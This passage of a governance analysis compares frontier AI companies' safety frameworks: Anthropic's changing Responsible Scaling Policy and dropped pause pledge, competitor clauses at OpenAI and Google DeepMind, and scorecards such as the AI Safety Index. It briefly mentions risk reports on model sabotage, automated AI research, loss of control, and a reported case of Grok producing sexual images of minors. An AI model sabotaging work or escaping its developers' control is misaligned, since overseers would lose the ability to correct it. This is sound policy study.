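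Few of the companies have promised to appoint internal auditors or an executive risk officer. Internal auditors are employees who check whether the rest of the company follows its own rules. They usually report to the board so that the managers they check can't silence them. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% for internal audit. An executive risk officer is a senior manager whose main job is to oversee risk, including when colleagues are pressing for a launch. Only Anthropic described a role like this in detail, scoring 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median score was 0%.

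The Accord could fill part of this gap, since it adds an external auditor and a board committee at six of the twelve companies. But the December commitments assign its internal team to monitor the safety of models. An internal auditor would also monitor managers, for instance by checking whether anyone overruled the team.

The frameworks also poorly define how much risk a company will accept. Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company's decision to release a model is therefore hard to challenge, because the company can call any remaining risk acceptable. Gradual changes in its standards are also hard to notice.

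Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which can cause a similar drift. Suppose each developer promises to release a model only if it gives an attacker at most 10% more help than the best model already available. Each release can then raise the baseline for the next. Ten releases in a row at the 10% limit would give an attacker about 2.6 times as much help as at the start, without any company breaking its promise.

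Companies also promise little about risks they haven't yet identified. Most frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk, chosen from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. No framework scored above 10% for having a process to identify entirely new kinds of risk, and few companies explain why they left out some of the known ones. Cohere is an exception. It excludes radiological and nuclear risks, as well as models that act or copy themselves autonomously, because it considers the research on them immature.

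Meta and xAI gave the best descriptions of how a harm might happen. Meta describes a scenario in which an AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help, and lists the abilities the system would need. Outsiders can then ask whether Meta tested for those abilities. Companies' plans for loss of control are much less developed. Most describe research they hope to do rather than safeguards they will apply.

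### A vague clause and a specific one

Stelling and colleagues quote the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary" from Google DeepMind's framework as an example of discretionary language. The word "may" permits updates but doesn't require them. "If deemed necessary" makes the permission depend on a judgment, without specifying who makes it or on what evidence. Google DeepMind would be acting consistently with the clause whether it made an update or went five years without one, so no internal company document could prove a breach.

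xAI's framework contained a commitment to share evaluation results, meaning what the company found when it tested its models. xAI then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Anyone could compare the promise with the release, and Stelling and colleagues cite it as a case of a company not following through. Nobody needed a leak or access to the model.

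Even a promise to share results is only partly specific. It's easy to notice when a company publishes nothing at launch, but harder to tell whether it has kept its word if it publishes two pages, leaves out the test with the worst result, or publishes everything three months later. A more specific promise would name the tests and commit to publishing the results on the day of release.

Google DeepMind could tighten its clause in the same way without having to predict the future. It could promise to review the relevant part of the framework every six months and publish the outcome, even if nothing changed. The company would still decide what the update should contain, and outsiders could see whether the review took place.

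Discretionary language is fairly easy to defend for technical details, such as which filter to use against biological misuse, because a company that commits to one safeguard now may find a better one in a year. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be pragmatic. Discretion is much harder to defend on questions like who can stop a launch, how often the company will repeat a test, or whether it will tell anyone the result. Yet companies also use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about pausing development, and often don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

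Companies may also have a legal reason to be vague. A company can be liable for breaking a detailed promise, and California can fine it for violating its own framework. Writing "we may consider an external audit" carries much less legal risk than promising an audit every year. Stelling and colleagues reply that this exposure is part of the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide. That is fair, but it won't persuade a company's lawyers unless the law also sets a minimum for what the framework must contain.

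Because of this discretion, Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better at helping companies develop their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account. This seems right, since an employee who knows what managers meant by "appropriate" can still use a vague rule in an argument about a launch, but the same rule is of little use to an outsider.

### How far to trust the scores

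The scores measure what companies wrote, so xAI's failure to publish a model card for Grok 4 did not lower its 16% score. They also understate the practices of any company that does more than it writes. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell which companies' scores are too high or too low.

The scores also don't measure whether a promised process is any good. A company can get credit for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that a dangerous model never reaches it. It can also get credit for promising an outside audit, then choose an auditor with too little expertise or independence to find problems. This is also the main risk with the auditors the Accord's signatories are now hiring.

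Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and say that low scores are to be expected in such a young field, since other industries have had decades to develop their methods. A score of 34% therefore should not be read as a failing exam mark. The differences between companies and the gap below the peer ceiling are more informative than the percentages themselves.

Small differences between companies mean little, however. Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20% when all four dimensions count equally, but if risk treatment counted twice, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22% to 21%. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers factors such as model cards and safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Individual scores also involve judgment, since two careful readers could disagree about whether a clause deserves 25% or 50%. The researchers published their quotations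 and reasoning for all 780 judgments, so readers can see where they disagree.

The scores apply to particular versions of the policies. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026.

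## How companies have changed their safety promises

Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. The company removed that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's policy has the longest history of any frontier safety framework, so its revisions are good evidence of how long such promises last.

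### Small changes, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards for the next level in place before its models reached that level. It also set precise testing rules, such as a full round of tests every three months.

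In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed these rules. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, the tests couldn't establish that the current model was at least a sixfold increase in scale away from the danger threshold, as the policy required.

Version 2.0, published the same day, extended the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic said that the three-month deadline had made teams rush and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and a three-day delay probably did no harm. But a company has the most reason to relax a rule it has just broken, and outsiders know about this breach only because Anthropic reported it.

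Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May it narrowed the security standard for ASL-3. The standard had never covered highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state, and the revision also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and less sophisticated ones working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

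Anthropic argued that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without its filters. It said this was more likely to happen through a trick that worked on the public model than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is disputable, because one employee who leaked the weights could give everyone an unfiltered copy. The timing also makes it hard to rule out that Anthropic changed the standard because it wasn't ready to meet the old one.

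### The competitor clause grows

The pause commitment always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that version 2.0 made the exception much wider. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

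Suppose a rival is about to release a model that could help novices make a biological weapon, and its filters are weaker than Anthropic's. Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, the company would have had to keep its own filters unless the rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. Under version 2.0, the rival's weaker filters alone could be enough reason for Anthropic to weaken its own. So the pause commitment had already become much easier to escape sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it.

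### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (24 February 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is largest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal its model weights, and that even a malicious chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment, improve its red-teaming and publish the results. These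 measures would help, but Anthropic could finish all of them and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

Anthropic kept the safeguards already in force but weakened its promises about the future. For models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, it still commits to ASL-3 protections, including filters at least as robust as its original ones, access controls, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and security for the weights. Protection against theft by states, which the old policy required at a higher safety level, is now only a recommendation. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without explaining why.

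The new version also reversed the competitor clause. Before, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and promises to do more in three situations, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
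- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay covers what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards or keeps them secret. If Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, it is now free to proceed, whereas the old default would have kept the stronger requirements in place. The company says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but the decision would be its own.

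### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document to make up for the looser commitments. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress. By October 2026 it had removed five goals, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves their old wording and dates.

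One of Anthropic's goals was to find ways around its own biological weapons filters more effectively than the outsiders it pays to do so. It met this goal almost three months early. Its automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two instead of weeks or months.

Another goal was to prototype a research environment with extreme security. Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted staff to work on other security improvements first. It then reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, although it had done little on the physical security that the original description included.

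The Anthropic goal with the least satisfying end was to make sure that the training of its model Claude followed its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the deadline. It had stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed, and it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. Outsiders can see this because the old goals are still online, but they mostly have to take Anthropic's word for the results.

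Risk Reports are more demanding than system cards, which usually cover a newly released model. A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic gives its evidence, describes its safeguards and estimates the remaining risk, then explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. It must also report noteworthy changes to the safeguards it described last time and any Roadmap goals it missed.

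The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The company could therefore report that the risk from the industry is unacceptably high and still release its next model.

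An outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive an almost unredacted report and publish their findings.

Anthropic has already allowed an outside review of part of a report before announcing that it had met the threshold for a highly capable model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the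 review, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something. METR's public disagreement on this important point is good evidence that the review wasn't a formality.

### The debate over the dropped pause

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem, as in the two-company game. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. But the old competitor clause already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in that case, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had "not yet arisen". So the collective action problem doesn't by itself explain why the old clause wasn't enough.

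The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive to give the public a misleading picture of the risk. Williams and Freund add that using the escape clause would have created a similar incentive to argue that a model added little risk even if it added a lot.

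Williams and Freund at first viewed Anthropic's update rather negatively. They thought that dropping its commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking that commitment would have drawn much more scrutiny than publishing a worrying Risk Report. A real pause might also have persuaded governments to act. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent. Some people had also lost trust in Anthropic, which had let them believe that the pause commitment was firmer than it was.

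The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. The company promises to make a good argument for going ahead, but it decides what counts as one. Anthropic partly concedes this, writing that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment looks like and that third parties should ideally judge the arguments. Until third parties do, Mowshowitz's objection seems right about releases, although it applies less to the duty to publish Risk Reports.

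After studying the policy more closely, Williams and Freund viewed it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it was better to be honest about that than to retain a promise the company wouldn't follow. They also valued the information about internal models, the Roadmap's concrete goals, the promise to match better safeguards elsewhere, and the fact that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing protection.

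The argument from honesty has merit, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to give up so much. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that the company could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve releases above a certain level of capability. Neither would set Anthropic back much in a race. They also argued that a company so worried about collective action should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

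### A moving threshold and an unpromised delay

Events later in 2026 provide some evidence on both sides. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

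The replacement threshold was a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automated research. If AI normally improved ninefold in a year, it would have to make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold wouldn't be met if AI tools kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed down, because a steady trend, it reasoned, might well continue without accelerating.

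This looks a lot like moving a threshold as models approach it. However, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it said the model hadn't crossed the old threshold, so it didn't use the threshold to avoid that work. According to a securities filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company declared on 10 November that the new threshold had been met. This fits the theory that a company will be more candid about a threshold when crossing it is less burdensome. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose important facts, so the declaration is weak evidence for the theory.

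The declaration may not trigger much, either. The rule on outside review applies only to reports covering a model that Anthropic has judged to cross the threshold. Anthropic based the declaration on its overall progress and on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it said it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

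Anthropic then slowed down, although it had not promised to. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), it delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

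So Anthropic could still pause after dropping its pause commitment. Like its pause in the summer, the delay is a costly signal. But the cost may be smaller than the collective action argument suggests. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it when it likes. On 2 December it still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, so it had not yet turned the delay into a rule.

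### Conditional promises at other companies

OpenAI added a competitor clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches four conditions. OpenAI must first:

1. rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed;
2. publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment;
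3. assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped only 60% and still meet the fourth condition. The third condition might prevent this, but OpenAI makes the assessment itself and could argue that attackers would simply use the rival's model. Only the public acknowledgement is easy for an outsider to check, and it would at least let customers and governments object.

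In the same update, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, to be handled through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies could describe their change as learning, but they reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether a frontier safety framework should cover this kind of risk.

Google DeepMind made its safeguards conditional in February 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite. It described them as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did. Under Meta's first framework, from the same month, a model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome. A Meta model might therefore not reach that level if a rival had already released one with the same dangerous ability.

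Anthropic doesn't appear to have used its competitor clause, and it rewrote the promise before it needed that exception. Its change log lists no such case, and in July 2026 the company still said the situation it feared hadn't arisen. If OpenAI used its own clause, that should also become public, unless OpenAI lowered a safeguard without calling the change an adjustment.

### Telling learning from weakening

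The table compares some of the main changes, with the wording in paraphrase.

| Promise | Old wording | New wording | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: testing interval (October 2024) | Full tests every three months | Every six months, or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power | The short interval led to rushed tests |
| Anthropic: competitor clause (October 2024) | Loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones | None in the change log |
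| Anthropic: tests for the next level (March 2025) | Define them by the time models reach the current level | Reconsider all thresholds when safeguards move up a level | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 security (May 2025) | Excludes highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | Excludes all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state | Theft by insiders adds little to the main threats |
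| OpenAI: safeguards (April 2025) | No exception for what rivals do | May adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | The risk landscape may change |
| Anthropic: pause (February 2026) | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front |

Most of these changes made a promise easier to keep, which is a reason for suspicion but not proof of bad faith. A first safety policy is likely to contain some useless rules, and a company will notice the rules that get in its way sooner than the ones that are too weak. But if companies are really learning, they should sometimes also make rules stricter. Anthropic did this with its procedures in 2026, when it gave its trust the power to approve outside reviewers and began requiring itself to disclose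 every redaction in a Risk Report. It hasn't similarly tightened its conditions for releasing a model.

A company's reason for changing a promise is also more convincing if outsiders can check it. Anthropic's claim that three months was too short for good tests would look weak if the tests it ran every six months were no better. Its claim that pausing alone would make the world less safe is much harder to check, because nobody can observe both what happens if it pauses and what happens if it doesn't.

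Change logs and redlines make this kind of checking possible. A change log lists what the company changed and why, while a redline marks every word it added or deleted. Readers need both because a company chooses what to put in its summary. Anthropic's web page about the March 2025 version mentioned its new promise to reconsider thresholds but not the older promise this replaced. The change log in the policy lists both. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out a similar change after the release of Claude Opus 4, and later clarified that a redline linked from the page discussed it.

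Anthropic's record-keeping has improved since then. It provides a redline for each of the four updates after version 3.0, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on recent changes to the policy. But Anthropic lists no redline for version 3.0, the most important revision. That version was a complete rewrite, so a redline would have been hard to read. A list of every promise Anthropic had removed or weakened would have been more useful.

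Even a perfect record of changes comes too late to stop them. Anthropic's board must approve each revision after consulting the trust, but the company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. If Anthropic had to publish a weaker rule 90 days before it took effect, staff, customers and lawmakers could object while the old rule still applied, and the company couldn't drop a safeguard the week before a launch that required it.

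## Scorecards based on what companies disclose

Redlines and change logs record what a company has promised. Several research groups have used public documents to check whether companies kept their promises, and have published the results as scores. These scorecards cover many companies, but most of their evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

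Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three: secure storage, an insider threat programme and limited access. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

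The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed months after the others, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on weight security, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (One version of the paper also gives 23%, because a table there credits Palantir with all three points while the text lists it at zero.)

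OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points. It missed points for having an insider threat programme, reporting its model's limitations, reporting its model's appropriate uses, empowering its safety teams, and helping citizens understand the technology. It may have met some or all of these five indicators without disclosing it, so its true score was somewhere between 83% and 100%, assuming its documents were accurate. Apple earned four points, so its true score could be anywhere between 13% and 100%. A low score therefore reveals much less about a company's conduct than a high one.

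Not disclosing a practice can also change a company's rank. Meta got none of the three points for the security of its model weights. If it met all three indicators but didn't publish the evidence, it should have tied with Google for third place.

The scoring was more generous when a promise didn't apply to a company. Half of the companies developed no models that produce sound or images but got full marks for watermarking. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way, and without the watermarking indicators its score would be 77% instead of 80%. Yet companies that developed few models of their own could get zero for not documenting how they protected model weights.

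Some points were also easy to earn because the commitments are vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter when a company's evidence didn't match the promise. Salesforce cited its programme for rewarding people who report security bugs, but got no point because it didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems.

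Six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, received the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may help raise scores, since the forum publishes guidance on safety practices. But its members are also large or specialised AI developers, which have more reason to test their models and more staff to write about the tests.

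Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments had changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to explain what they did differently because of it.

### The 2024 election accord

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed a voluntary accord in Munich to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed the accord and concluded that voluntary commitments are no substitute for enforceable rules and outside oversight.

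The center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done about each numbered commitment. Amazon (2025) described its red-teaming, watermarks and industry partnerships but did not mention elections. Google was more specific. It had restricted the election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer and required advertisers to disclose digitally altered material in election ads.

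The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated how complete and substantial these answers were, but accepted them as truthful without checking them against outside sources. This method avoids penalizing companies for leaving information off their websites, but it favors companies that write good letters.

Compliance with the accord was difficult to check because, as the Brennan Center had pointed out earlier, the accord set no benchmarks and didn't require companies to report their progress. It also focused on the 2024 elections. Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) asked companies to commit to the accord for future elections too, and warned that a policy is not enough unless the company carries it out.

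### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard on AI safety, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), is broader. Published in July, it graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A+ to F in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

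| Company | Overall | Previous edition (winter 2025) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
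| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety, the weakest domain, covers a company's preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ in this domain, mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers, but found no explicit safety strategy at either company.

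In risk assessment, the reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial, like the one with novices described for the imaginary model K, on the flagship models reviewed. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of its outside tests relative to its own use of a model, and it admitted that the tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. This admission makes OpenAI look worse, but outsiders know even less about the other companies' testing.

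Four companies' grades fell from the previous edition and only Meta's rose. But of the seven companies also graded a year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), only xAI's score has fallen since then, from 1.23 points to 0.65 (a C is worth 2.0). Google DeepMind rose from 1.76 to 2.01 and Meta from 1.06 to 1.32.

Some of these changes may come from the index rather than the companies. The latest edition added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use of AI, and a new reviewer joined the panel. xAI didn't return the survey for the first time since the index began, so the reviewers had less evidence about it. But they also had serious complaints about its conduct, and cited reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of minors.

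### The finding on pause pledges

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. This matches the changes in the companies' own documents. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their safeguards depend on what rivals did about a year earlier, so Anthropic's retreat didn't start the trend, though it may have made other companies' promises less credible.

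Anthropic got a C+ overall both before and after it dropped its pause commitment. The index averages scores from six domains, and safety frameworks are one of them, so losing a full letter grade there would have lowered Anthropic's overall score by only 0.17 points. Improvements in other domains could easily make up for that. An average is a reasonable way to compare companies across many practices, but it can hide the loss of a promise that mattered more than most.

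The index's evidence ends before Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, so their grades don't reflect those pauses.

### Objections to the index

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. A panel less worried about losing control of AI would probably have given higher grades for existential safety.

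The reviewers' views probably affect the level of the grades more than the ranking. Without the existential safety grades, the top four companies would each have a higher average but stay in the same order. It is harder to know how much the reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. If it published them without the reviewers' names, readers could see whether a C came from seven similar judgments or from a mix of Bs and Ds.

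Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so businesses that use them can decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that models open to outside scrutiny are a check on that risk.

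This is a fair objection to some of the indicators. One measures whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is very hard for a company that gives away the weights. But even with open models, Mistral can publish a safety framework, as it promised to do in Seoul, and test for dangerous abilities before a release. Such tests arguably matter more for open models, because a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

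Missing documentation is not the only reason open models score low. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, in which open-weight models did worst. Mistral could reply that its customers add their own controls, which is a reasonable answer for careful businesses but not for users who want to do harm.

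### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A third group of researchers measures how much companies reveal about their models, from the training data to the effects on society, rather than grading safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used or which outsiders tested the model before release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025.

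IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

It's hard to know how much of the fall in scores since 2024 comes from companies disclosing less. The researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several more demanding, so the same disclosures could earn fewer points. Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it remained one of the top scorers.

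Companies also became less cooperative. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, but in 2025 only 30% did, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral were among those that prepared a report in 2024 but left the researchers to prepare it in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37. Refusing to take part probably lowers a company's score less if it already publishes a lot.

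### Late reports under the Seoul commitments

Annual scorecards can miss information that arrives late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly on 25 March 2025 without a model card. One of its product leaders told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release.

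That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google told Time that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5. But the main complaint was that the test results weren't public when people started using the model. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a new model, so Google could defend itself on the wording. But if a company can postpone a report by calling a release experimental, it can do so indefinitely.

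xAI's delay is easier to judge, because xAI set the date itself. In February 2025, when the Seoul signatories' frameworks were due, it published a draft that applied only to future models, and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May without a public explanation from xAI, which published the finished framework in August. A draft that covered none of xAI's existing models was a weak way to meet the Seoul deadline.

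Neither delay would show up in a scorecard that checks once a year whether a document exists. Outsiders could fix this without the companies' help by recording the number of days between a model's release and its safety report.

### Where the rankings agree and conflict

The table compares the three scorecards for companies that appear in at least two of them. For the Transparency Index, it shows a company's group instead of its exact score where the group is more informative.

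| Company | White House commitments (evidence to December 2024) | Transparency Index (December 2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Middle group, average 36 | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Middle group | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Middle group | C |
| Meta | 67% | Middle group | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not graded |
| xAI | Didn't sign | 14 | F |
| Mistral | Didn't sign | Bottom group, average 15 | F |

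Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score higher than Meta on both scorecards that deal mainly with safety, and Anthropic and OpenAI also came first and second when SaferAI scored the text of the frameworks. xAI and Mistral score badly on every scorecard that includes them. This agreement is some evidence that the differences are real, but it is weaker because the scorecards aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of the evidence it had collected. Two of the researchers behind the White House study also worked on the Transparency Index and modelled the study on it. All the groups read many of the same company documents, so if a company describes its tests inaccurately, they could all make the same mistake.

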